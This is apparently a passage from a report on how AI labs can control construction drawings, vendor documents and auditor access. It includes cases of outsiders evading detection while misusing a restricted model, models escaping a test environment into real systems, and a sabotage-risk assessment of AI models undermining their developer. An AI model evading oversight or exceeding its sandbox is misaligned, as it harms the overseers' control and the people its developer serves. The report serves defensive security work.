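A commercial data centre can adopt most of the paperwork with few changes. Writing the plan before the contract, appointing an independent manager and restricting the alarm drawings should cost little compared with building a server hall. Small subcontractors may find it harder. Brown and colleagues note the cost to small businesses when the government's document-handling rules pass down to them. A lab can reduce that cost by letting these firms use its own secure viewer, so they don't have to buy one.

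The approval step needs adapting because a private lab has no accrediting official. As with access requests, the approver shouldn't be responsible for meeting the project's deadline, so an executive outside construction is a better choice than the construction director.

The rules on staff are the hardest to transfer to AI labs. The specifications say that US companies should use US citizens to design and build SCIFs, though they allow permanent residents and, with extra precautions, other foreign nationals. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, argued that US clearances are too slow for AI companies and that labs depend heavily on technical staff who aren't citizens. She also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation of government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. She was discussing lab staff, but a lab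 building several halls at once could hardly wait for construction workers to get clearances either. It can check workers' identities and employment histories itself, and limit how much of the building each of them sees.

Labs should also be wary of suppliers who offer prefabricated rooms "built to SCIF standards". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that such claims may be inaccurate.

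### Digital building models

Designers of large buildings now often work in a building information model, a shared three-dimensional database in which every wall, pipe and camera is an object with properties such as its maker, room and maintenance date. A thief with the model could use the software to list all the cameras and their positions, rather than searching hundreds of sheets of paper drawings for them.

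ISO 19650-5 is the international standard for handling building information models securely. It sets out principles and requirements for "security-minded" information management (ISO, 2020). ISO confirmed the 2020 edition in 2025, so it is still current. The standard also covers sensitive information about any project, asset, product or service, which would include a site survey or a maintenance contract.

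According to an official description of the draft, the standard would cover a building's life from the first idea through procurement, design, construction and handover to demolition. The standard would therefore be a useful complement to the construction security plan, which covers only the building work. A firm that replaces the chillers ten years later will need many of the same drawings. The description says that the people running the project choose what to hide, so a lab still has to decide which objects in its model are sensitive.

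### The NIST draft and the SL5 standard

Two documents from 2026 deal specifically with AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's July draft for NIST divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management. The zones are defined by what the machines do and don't correspond to rooms on a floor plan. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. It recommends designing security in from the start but has no rules on who may hold a drawing.

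NIST accepted comments on this first draft until 25 September, so the final version may differ. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data-centre security standard, which suggests that wider guidance is coming. Industry guidance is also at an early stage. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) are a foundation for more detailed advice on physical security that the association has not yet written.

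The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers buildings in much more detail. It comes from the SL5 Task Force and aims for RAND's highest level of protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that the task force's project has more than 50 participants from labs, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security. The standard treats physical security as the foundation for every other protection and bases its construction requirements on part of ICD 705.

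Which part applies depends on whether a lab is concerned only with theft of weights and encryption keys, or also with sabotage, theft of algorithms and AI systems acting on their own. According to the standard, SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres.

The standard's summary of ICD 705 lists perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing and protection against stray electronic signals. The list doesn't include control of construction documents, so a lab should add its own version of item k.

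According to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, the secure network can include remote offices, for example in San Francisco. The applicable ICD 705 guidance also covers those offices. A lab would therefore have to control the plans of any office floors it rents, but the landlord and earlier tenants may still have copies.

The SL5 Task Force (2026; version 0.1 dated March, latest update 4 June) wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Six months is enough to replace locks and guards, but a lab can't recall drawings it sent to bidders three years earlier. A lab that may want to reach SL5 later therefore has to control its drawings from the first sketch.

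### A cooling contractor asks for the full model

Suppose a lab is adding cooling to hall 3, and the contractor asks for the full building model. The request is reasonable because the pipes have to pass through walls and around cable trays, and the contractor's software can find every collision if it has every object. But the model also shows the cameras, the guard posts and the room where the lab keeps its encryption keys. The site security manager therefore asks what the contractor has to design. The answer is a pipe route from the plant room to the hall, so the manager approves an extract of the model instead of the full version.

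| In the full model | In the contractor's extract |
|---|---|
| Plant room and existing cooling pipes for hall 3 | Everything |
| Walls, floors and beams along the route | Position, thickness, fire rating and the weight they can carry |
| Cable trays and other ducts along the route | Plain blocks marked "keep clear" |
| Racks in hall 3 | Heat load and water connection for each row |
| Cameras, alarm sensors and guard posts | Nothing |
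| Key room and other halls | Nothing |
| Room names and designers' notes | Room numbers only |

Staff should copy the approved objects into a new file rather than hide layers in the original, because the recipient may be able to turn hidden layers back on. It's also better to cut the extract along a plain boundary around the pipe route, because a contractor who sees every room on a corridor except one can tell which room is sensitive.

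The contractor sends its proposed route back to the lab, where a coordinator checks it against the full model. If a pipe would block a camera's view, the coordinator replies, "Lower this section by 40 centimetres," without giving the reason.

The extract has to show roughly how much power the hall will consume, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling contractor's system must remove. Deleting the figure wouldn't help, because the contractor could calculate it from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. A litre of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms, so a system that pumps 240 litres a second and warms the water by 10 degrees removes about 10 megawatts of heat (240 × 4.2 × 10 = 10,080 kilowatts).

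The contractor also decides where to put the shut-off valves. A saboteur would want the drawing that shows them more than most of the drawings the lab removed, and the lab can't hide it from the contractor who draws it. The lab can have the contractor work in the lab's viewer from the start, so that the drawing never exists only on the contractor's machines.

Three named designers can open the extract from 2 March to 15 May. From 1 June to 28 August, the installers use tablets that show only the area where they are working, and they return the tablets each evening. Each group's access ends on its final date unless the manager renews it for a stated reason, such as a late delivery.

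At handover the lab needs as-built drawings, which record what the installers actually built, including the valve they had to move by two metres. These are more accurate than the design drawings and therefore more useful to an attacker. The lab recovers them in five steps:

1. The contractor enters its changes in the lab's viewer, so the master copy stays with the lab.
2. One of the lab's engineers walks the route and checks the drawings against the pipes.
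3. The site security manager collects the prints, checks them against the list of those issued, and wipes the tablets.
4. The contractor lists any copies that it or its suppliers still hold, deletes them and confirms this in writing.
5. The lab makes the final payment.

The contractor may need some records for its guarantee or insurance. An equipment list and test results will often be enough, so the route drawings can stay at the lab. The lab still can't be sure that nobody kept a copy, and deleted files may survive in backups for months. It should therefore assume that outsiders could obtain the pipe layout, and put locks and alarms on the valves.

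### What outsiders can see anyway

A lab has a fair chance of hiding internal cable routes, camera coverage and the location of key rooms, because few outsiders need to know them, but almost no chance of hiding the site, the building's outer shape or its approximate power capacity.

Satellite images show the outline of a data centre, its substation and the cooling equipment on or around it. The research group Epoch AI uses these images, permits and company statements to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centres, partly by counting cooling units. Aircraft can get a closer view. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, published aerial images that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had applied for a permit for 15.

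Aerial photographs taken before the roof goes on may also show the interior layout. The lab can reduce this risk by building the inner walls of sensitive rooms after the roof is in place.

Permits reveal much of the same information. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and air-pollution permits usually state their number and size. The US Clean Air Act bars companies from keeping emissions data confidential as a trade secret. Suppose a permit lists 40 generators of 3 megawatts each. If four are spares, the other 36 supply 108 megawatts, and if cooling and other equipment use a sixth of that, about 90 megawatts are left for the computers. Both assumptions are guesses, but the estimate is close enough to show the scale of the cluster.

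Public-records laws, which let anyone request government documents, often make exceptions for security. Virginia, which has more data-centre capacity than any other US state, allows officials to withhold drawings if releasing them would endanger the security of certain buildings. The exception doesn't cover information about a building's structural or environmental soundness. Exceptions vary between states, and officials may be allowed to release a document even when an exception applies. A lab should find out how an office treats drawings before filing them, and leave out any detail that the office doesn't require.

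### The case for disclosure

Residents rarely ask for maps of a data centre's security cameras, but they do want to know how much water and electricity it will use, how loud it will be, what its generators will emit and whether their bills will rise. Local governments need the same figures to plan water supplies and roads, and their fire crews need to know where the batteries and fuel are.

In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop *The Oregonian* newspaper from getting records of how much water Google's data centres there used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city council approved a water agreement for more Google data centres while the figures were still secret, so residents could not judge the agreement before the vote. The city dropped the case in 2022, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

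Attackers can do much of their scouting by reading a planning file from another country, without passing a guard, and the file may stay online for as long as the building stands. This is a strong reason to keep internal drawings out of the file, but a much weaker reason to withhold annual water use, total power or the number of generators. Those figures don't show where a pipe runs, and a state can estimate the size of a cluster by counting cooling units in satellite images. Withholding the figures mainly keeps them from the neighbours, who don't have analysts to study the images.

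US law on hazardous chemicals already makes a similar distinction. A data centre that stores large amounts of diesel or battery acid has to report them to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. Members of the public can ask to see the report, but the owner can have a chemical's exact location on the site withheld.

A lab can follow the same principle by preparing two sets of documents. The public set gives the building's outline and height, its total power and water use, and its noise and emissions. The second set, for inspectors and fire crews, adds the internal hazards and escape routes. Residents then depend on officials to check what the public set omits, so any confidentiality agreement the lab asks officials to sign should leave them free to report safety problems.

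## Sharing documents with vendors and contractors

Builders are the first outsiders to need a lab's plans. Once a site is running, other companies repair its storage drives, monitor its alarms, test its defences and supply data for the lab's models. Each needs some information about the lab's systems and, unless the lab arranges otherwise, keeps it on computers the lab doesn't control.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vendors with access to information as an attack vector. They also list front operations and ruses, which could include an attacker posing as a supplier. A lab therefore has to verify a vendor's identity before deciding what to show it.

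### From request to deletion

Suppose drives in the weight store keep failing, and the manufacturer's support team asks for a diagnostic bundle, a set of files that the storage software collects automatically. The bundle contains the error codes that the manufacturer needs. It also contains machine names, network addresses and the names of administrators' accounts. The lab can handle the request in seven steps:

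1. **Decide what the vendor must know.** A storage engineer asks which fault the manufacturer suspects and which readings would confirm it. The answer is the error codes, software versions and temperatures of the 40 drives that failed.
2. **Try a sanitised summary.** The engineer copies those readings into a table. She keeps the serial numbers, because the manufacturer uses them to trace a faulty batch, but leaves out the racks and machine names.
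3. **Host anything further on the lab's own system.** If the manufacturer also needs the storage layout, its engineers read it in the lab's viewer.
4. **Name the readers.** The manufacturer names two engineers, and each gets a separate login. The lab sends nothing to a shared support address.
5. **Bind subcontractors.** The manufacturer needs the lab's written consent before it passes anything to another company.
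6. **Set an end date.** Access ends when the manufacturer closes the case, or after 30 days if nobody closes it.
7. **Confirm return or deletion.** The manufacturer lists its copies, including attachments in its ticketing system, and deletes them. A named manager confirms this in writing.

The summary will be enough for most requests, and the lab then has only one table to worry about. Support files have led to break-ins. In 2023 an attacker got into the support system of Okta, which runs login services for other companies, and took files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. The attacker used these to take over five customers' sessions. A customer who had removed the tokens before uploading a file would have lost much less.

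As with building contractors, the lab can't check that every copy is gone. The contract should also state which AI services the vendor may use on the lab's documents. If a support engineer pastes an extract into an outside chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot has a copy too.

If a vendor passes a document to four subcontractors and each of them passes it to four more, 21 companies hold it, and every extra reader adds to the chance of a leak. A vendor's request for consent to share a document should therefore name the subcontractor and its readers and describe the task. The subcontractor should accept the same handling rules and end date as the vendor, and report any breach directly to the lab within a day, because a report passed up through two other companies may take weeks. Ideally, the subcontractor should also sign a short agreement with the lab, because a lab often can't enforce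 a contract between two other companies.

### Files, viewers and clean rooms

A lab can send a vendor the document, let the vendor's staff read it in a viewer, or have them read it in a clean room, which is a controlled place or system where outsiders can read sensitive material but cannot take it away. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Cost to the lab | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
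|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a file | A few minutes | Interception on the way, if the lab encrypts the file | Copying, forwarding and reading after the job ends |
| View-only access on the lab's system | About an hour for each reader, plus the viewer software | Downloads, forwarding and access after the end date | Photographs of the screen, handwritten notes |
| Supervised clean room | A supervisor for every hour of reading, plus travel | Photographs, unchecked notes and borrowed logins | Remembering what was on the page |

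Sending a file is reasonable for Internal documents, and hard to avoid when the vendor's software has to process the file. View-only access is the best choice for most Restricted documents. It takes little more work than sending the file, and the lab can revoke access at any time. The lab also gets its own record of who opened the document, although people who share a login will appear as one person.

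A clean room suits Highly restricted documents that someone can read in a day or two. The supervisor collects phones at the door, provides a laptop with no network connection and checks any notes before they leave the room. A three-week job would take up three weeks of the supervisor's time. A virtual clean room takes less staff time, because the technician works through a remote desktop and lab staff inspect only what he asks to export. However, he keeps his phone and could use it to photograph the screen.

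### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI is the clearest public example of a vendor mishandling labs' documents. The company pays contractors to write and grade the examples that labs use to train models. In June 2025, Business Insider reviewed 85 of its Google Docs, totaling thousands of pages, and found that anyone with the link could open them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that anyone could also edit some of them.

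At least seven of the files were Google manuals marked confidential. They described weaknesses in Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and included instructions for contractors on how to correct them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training chatbots to speak. Other files described at least ten projects for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, including "Project Xylophone", which had 700 prompts for improving conversation.

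Scale gave projects codenames to hide the clients' identities, but contractors could see through them, and some files still carried Google's branding.

Scale also exposed information about its contractors. Spreadsheets listed their email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and other files recorded pay disputes. An attacker could have used these files to find aggrieved workers to bribe.

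Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents on systems it managed. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond. The documents concerned training data, not cluster plans, and Ticong names nobody who misused them. But the case shows how a vendor handled its clients' documents, and employees at a maintenance firm could as easily share a lab's floor plan by link to save time.

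Google's manuals were stored in a Google product but under Scale's account, so Scale's staff decided who could open them. If clients had hosted the documents in their own accounts, they could have blocked public links. The case also shows why a contract should let a lab recall its documents when a vendor's ownership changes. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale a few weeks earlier, so a company partly owned by Meta held manuals from two of Meta's rivals.

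A vendor's employees can also take documents with them. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, a rival data supplier, and a former Scale manager. Scale alleged that the manager copied more than 100 documents, reportedly including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Vendors that compete for the same clients have an obvious use for one another's files.

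### The Mercor breach and Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in April 2026. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that stole login details. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

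Another gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code. It published samples that appeared to contain chat messages and internal tickets. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about those claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

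A subcontractor clause wouldn't have covered LiteLLM, because companies can use the library without signing a contract with its developers. A lab can limit the damage from this kind of attack by sharing fewer documents with the vendor.

Data from Mercor may have helped outsiders reach one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to about 50 organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited documents and one person familiar with the matter, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

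According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly combined his login with information from the Mercor breach to locate Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* identifies that information as the naming formats of Anthropic's earlier models. The group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased models.

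Anthropic initially confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no breach outside that environment and no effect on its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that it was unclear at the time which vendor was involved.

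The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The evidence about how the group found the model and about Mercor's role is weaker, because the other news articles repeat Bloomberg's account.

In an August Risk Report covering February to July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case of misuse by a small number of contractors who worked for its data-labelling vendors. Through a flaw, they had got hold of an API key, a code that lets a program use a service. Anthropic had learned of this through an outside tip in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and that the route stayed open for several weeks.

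The month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match Bloomberg's story, so the two accounts probably describe the same access, though some details differ. Bloomberg reported that the contractor worked for a firm that evaluates models and that the group used his login.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to judge a model's answers. Anthropic had been running them without its filters for biological weapons, a gap that lasted eleven months according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of February's risk from "very low" to "low". A lab's list of places to search for sensitive documents should therefore include every platform its vendors use.

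If Bloomberg's account is right, the group used knowledge of how Anthropic named its models, which many labs would label Internal. Such knowledge is of almost no use to an intruder if the lab checks whether each login has permission for the particular model it requests. Nolan's article on the Mercor breach appeared five days before Anthropic announced Mythos, which left little time to change the names. After a vendor reports a breach, the lab should list what the vendor held and change whatever it can, starting with passwords, keys and addresses.

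Approving whole companies also gives many people access. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, said thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to the model. He said a leak "was bound to happen".

These failures may not have required a sophisticated attacker. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could feasibly get in through exposed logins, misconfigured systems or compromised software suppliers.

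Anthropic tightened its terms for some outside partners after a separate set of incidents, in which its models got into real systems from a third party's test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to written practices. For example, testers should keep API keys outside the test environment and verify its isolation before each evaluation. Anthropic resumed the evaluations with those practices in place, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A lab can likewise withhold documents until a vendor accepts its terms.

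### A penetration tester asks for the network diagram

Suppose a lab hires a penetration-testing firm to find out whether someone who controls an employee's laptop could reach the weight store. Two testers will each work for 15 days, and the firm asks for the cluster's full network diagram.

The testers could work without the network diagram, as a real intruder might have to. But if mapping the network took 8 of their 30 working days, the lab would spend more than a quarter of the testing budget on learning what its own engineers already know, so it agrees to share part of the diagram.

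| Decision | What the lab chooses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Routes from the office network to the edge of the weight store, with addresses | The test doesn't involve other halls or the arrangement of copies inside the store |
| Format | View-only, on two laptops that the lab lends | Testers can use the addresses in their tools without taking them away |
| Readers | The two testers and the colleague who checks their work | The firm's sales and accounts staff don't need the diagram |
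| Duration | 4 to 22 May, then 15 to 17 June | The June visit checks repairs, so it covers only routes with faults |
| Final report | The lab owns it and holds the only copy | It contains working instructions for a break-in |

The testers also need to know what they mustn't touch, such as the controls for cooling and fire alarms. The lab can give them a list of forbidden addresses without stating what each one controls.

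The lab could also test how much the diagram helps an attacker by withholding it from one tester for the first five days. If a colleague with the diagram reaches the weight store on day 2 and she is still mapping the network on day 5, the diagram would probably save a thief several days too. The comparison is rough, because one tester may simply be better at the job, but it would give the lab some evidence from its own network.

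By the end of the test, the testers' notes and screenshots are more dangerous than the diagram because they show which routes work. The testers should keep them on the borrowed laptops and write the report there. If the firm normally uses an online reporting service, the lab should treat that service as a subcontractor and either approve or forbid it.

The contract has to settle who owns the report. In the United States and Britain, a firm that writes a report as an independent contractor usually keeps the copyright unless it agrees in writing to transfer it, even though the client paid for the work. Owning the copyright wouldn't entitle the lab to the firm's copies, so the contract also needs a clause on deleting them.

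A firm that tests a lab's security has a fair reason to want a copy of its report. If thieves break in a year later, the lab might claim that the testers missed a fault they had reported. The firm can protect itself by keeping a hash of the final version instead, which is a short code calculated from the file. An altered file would produce a different code. In a dispute, the lab produces the report and the firm checks that the code matches. This works because the testers report only to the lab. An independent auditor, who has to convince other people, may need to keep more.

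If the testers find a fault in a commercial product, such as a network switch, the contract should let them report it to the manufacturer after the lab has protected itself. Other customers have the same switch, and the manufacturer can fix the fault without learning where the testers found it.

### Supplier standards, questionnaires and certificates

NIST has published two documents that a lab can draw on when it writes vendor contracts. SP 800-161 covers the risks that suppliers bring. Boyens, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, address it to the buyer, who should impose duties on suppliers through contracts. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that compares security standards, quotes its main terms on access:

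- Supplier agreements should include access-control policies for both buildings and computer systems.
- Only vetted contractor staff should have privileged accounts, which carry administrators' powers.
- The buyer should have a process for temporary accounts, for example when a contractor sends a replacement for someone who is ill.
- Main contractors should follow the same rules and pass them on to relevant subcontractors.

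SP 800-171 applies to companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, under a US government contract. These companies must limit access to authorised people, disable accounts nobody needs and remove access when an employee leaves. The third revision of SP 800-171 explicitly requires them to manage supply-chain risks, according to ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents.

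A lab's own floor plans don't normally fall into that category, so neither document binds the lab's vendors unless the lab writes the terms into a contract. Even then, the terms are general, so the lab has to add which document it is sharing, who may read it and the date their access ends.

Questionnaires also may not show what a vendor's staff do in practice. A vendor may honestly answer "yes" to "Do you restrict access to those who need it?" while one of its project managers shares a lab's diagram through a link anyone can open. A security certificate shows that an auditor examined the company's controls within a stated scope, but that scope may leave out the office or software that handles the lab's documents, and auditors usually check only a sample.

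Suppose a vendor has 2,000 shared folders and 20 of them, or 1 per cent, are open to anyone with the link. An auditor who checks 25 folders at random has about a 78 per cent chance of missing all 20 (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78), and a 1.25 per cent chance (25 in 2,000) of checking the one folder that holds the lab's diagram.

Questionnaires and certificates can help a lab reject careless vendors before it shares anything. Once a vendor holds a document, the lab should ask for a list, taken from the sharing settings, of every account that can open it. The lab should also try the link from an account that shouldn't have access. If the document is on the lab's own system, the lab can do both without the vendor's help.

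### Cloud providers

The usual sequence doesn't work for cloud providers, because they create many of the most sensitive documents themselves. Anthropic uses clusters run by Amazon and Google, and OpenAI uses data halls run by Microsoft and Oracle. The company that runs a hall has the hall's floor plan, guard schedule, power drawings and repair records, and the lab may never have seen them. When the lab leaves, it can't expect the provider to delete the plans of the provider's own building.

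The lab can still withhold what each machine is for. A provider's support staff may see the names customers give their storage and read their support tickets, so both need neutral wording. The lab can also keep its encryption keys outside the provider's control. Neutral names only make it harder for a curious employee to work out what is stored, because a provider that sees terabytes arrive after each training run and then sit almost unread may still guess that they are backups.

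The provider also has to control its own staff and contractors. A lab that rents a whole site can ask the provider to:

- use a codename for the lab in work orders and maintenance records;
- keep a list of the people who know which halls the lab uses, including guards and repair firms;
- keep the lab's network designs from the provider's own AI researchers;
- tell the lab within a day if somebody takes documents about those halls.

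The separation from researchers matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models of their own.

A provider may refuse to show a customer its guard schedule, sometimes with good reason. Amazon Web Services, for example, doesn't offer customers tours of its shared data centres, because visitors would come close to other customers' equipment. Providers usually share an auditor's report instead, which has the same weakness as any certificate. A lab that spends billions of dollars on a dedicated site can probably negotiate more, such as a visit by its security staff to read the plans in the provider's clean room.

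Employees who leave a cloud provider remember how its systems work. In 2019 a former Amazon Web Services engineer stole data on more than 100 million people that the bank Capital One stored in Amazon's cloud. She got in through a badly configured firewall. Amazon said the underlying cloud had worked as designed, so the attack may not have required inside knowledge. The case still shows that a lab should configure its own cloud settings assuming that some attackers know the provider's systems well.

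Google DeepMind is in a different position because it belongs to Google, which runs its own data centres. The two can share documents without a vendor contract, so the authorisation list has to specify which staff at each may read the other's plans.

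## Giving auditors, regulators and whistleblowers what they need

Unlike a vendor, who reads a lab's documents to do work the lab wants done, an auditor reads them to check whether the lab's security claims are true, and may conclude that they aren't. If a lab says that only 40 people can open its weight-storage design, for example, outsiders need evidence to check that claim. The most useful evidence, such as the authorisation list and the access logs, would also help a thief.

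Labs have a fair argument for refusing auditors access, because each auditor is another person who could leak the design. If each reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, adding three auditors to 40 existing readers raises the annual risk from 3.9 to 4.2 per cent. That increase is small, but an auditor who knows the designs of five labs is a more attractive target than an engineer who knows one lab's design.

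The argument for outside checks is that a lab doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. If criminals use stolen weights to attack hospitals, patients suffer much of the harm, while the lab keeps the money it saved on security. A lab could also mark a report on its own failings "Highly restricted", which would hide it from people who would demand fixes.

Much of this conflict disappears if outsiders ask whether a control works rather than how it is built. The remaining questions are who may check and what the lab has to show them.

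### What labs have to disclose

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI that cover security. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must each publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

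New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses nearly the same words but requires a description "in detail". Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026).

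The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days |
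| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | The same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit report | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; EU enforcement of the underlying duties began in August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to manage risk | The framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

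None of the state laws requires a lab to publish a network diagram, a floor plan or a guard schedule. A lab could write that it encrypts stored weights and requires two people to approve each transfer, without saying where the weights are or who approves. The California and New York laws require a lab to describe its practices and then follow that description, but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, they set no minimum standard for the plan.

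The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to give the European AI Office, which supervises these models, "a description of all security mitigations implemented". Signatories can leave sensitive details out of the public summaries, but they are supposed to give the AI Office the full text unless national security law prevents it. The lab should label this description Highly restricted, like its document inventory, and limit who prepares it.

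The duty to report incidents is narrower than it appears. In all three states, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, although the definition also covers catastrophic harm from other causes. A lab may therefore have nothing to report under these laws if its weights are stolen but no one has yet been hurt. The definition also doesn't list leaked floor plans.

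Access controls can also cover the officials who receive confidential reports. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to limit reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", and Illinois uses the same phrase. All three states exempt these reports and incident reports from public-records requests.

### Redaction

The state laws let a lab remove material from its published documents where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The lab has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An adequate note might read:

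> Two paragraphs were removed because they name the systems that approve transfers of model weights. Publishing the names would show an intruder which systems to attack first.

The note reveals that such systems exist, but that information is probably already in the framework. If the note said only "removed for security reasons", readers couldn't tell whether the missing detail was sensitive or just embarrassing.

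Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, shows that a redacted document can still be informative. In it, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models might undermine its work, and concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic removed some sensitive passages from the public version, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a fuller version and published its opinion. Readers could follow the main argument and learn where METR disagreed with it, but they had to rely on METR for the missing passages.

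Delaney and colleagues also recommend that reports to regulators put information about insider threats, such as how a lab vets staff and monitors access, in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use it as a guide. They suggest considering whether a misbehaving AI system could get hold of the report. But they say a lab generally shouldn't withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it just because the information is confidential.

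Illinois officials may not be entitled to an unredacted audit report. The lab sends them a redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the lab may still redact it. But another clause in the law exempts "any unredacted version" in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to hold one in some cases. Until a court or the state settles the point, the auditor may be the only outsider who reads everything.

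### How auditors can read without taking copies

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The lab must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may forbid taking notes, making copies or removing papers. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

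Two papers from January 2026 describe how such access could work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of whole companies, including their information security. Some of the contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal mainly with access to models, but they also cover the documents that evaluators need. Both papers borrow methods from other industries:

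- **On-site reading.** Auditors read in a room at the lab, under escort. They use temporary accounts that switch off automatically, and the lab logs each file they open.
- **Clean rooms.** The lab can use the same ones for auditors as for vendors.
- **Clean teams.** A few members of the audit firm read the sensitive material and tell their colleagues only what they concluded. They stay out of work where the knowledge could create a conflict, such as advising a rival lab.
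- **Divided audits.** One auditor examines the access logs and another inspects the building, so neither learns everything.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** An auditor who leaks owes damages and may lose the right to practise.

Charnock and colleagues raise the risk that evaluators who work for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A clean team addresses this risk. They think methods from other industries can probably control the security risks, though this is a judgement and not the result of a trial at an AI lab. They also warn that the arrangements take up the time of staff the lab may not be able to spare.

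Restrictions can also make an audit useless. An auditor who may not take notes can't compare 40 names across three systems from memory. A sensible compromise is to let her take notes that stay in a sealed folder at the lab, where she can consult them the following year. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access. They say that if a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

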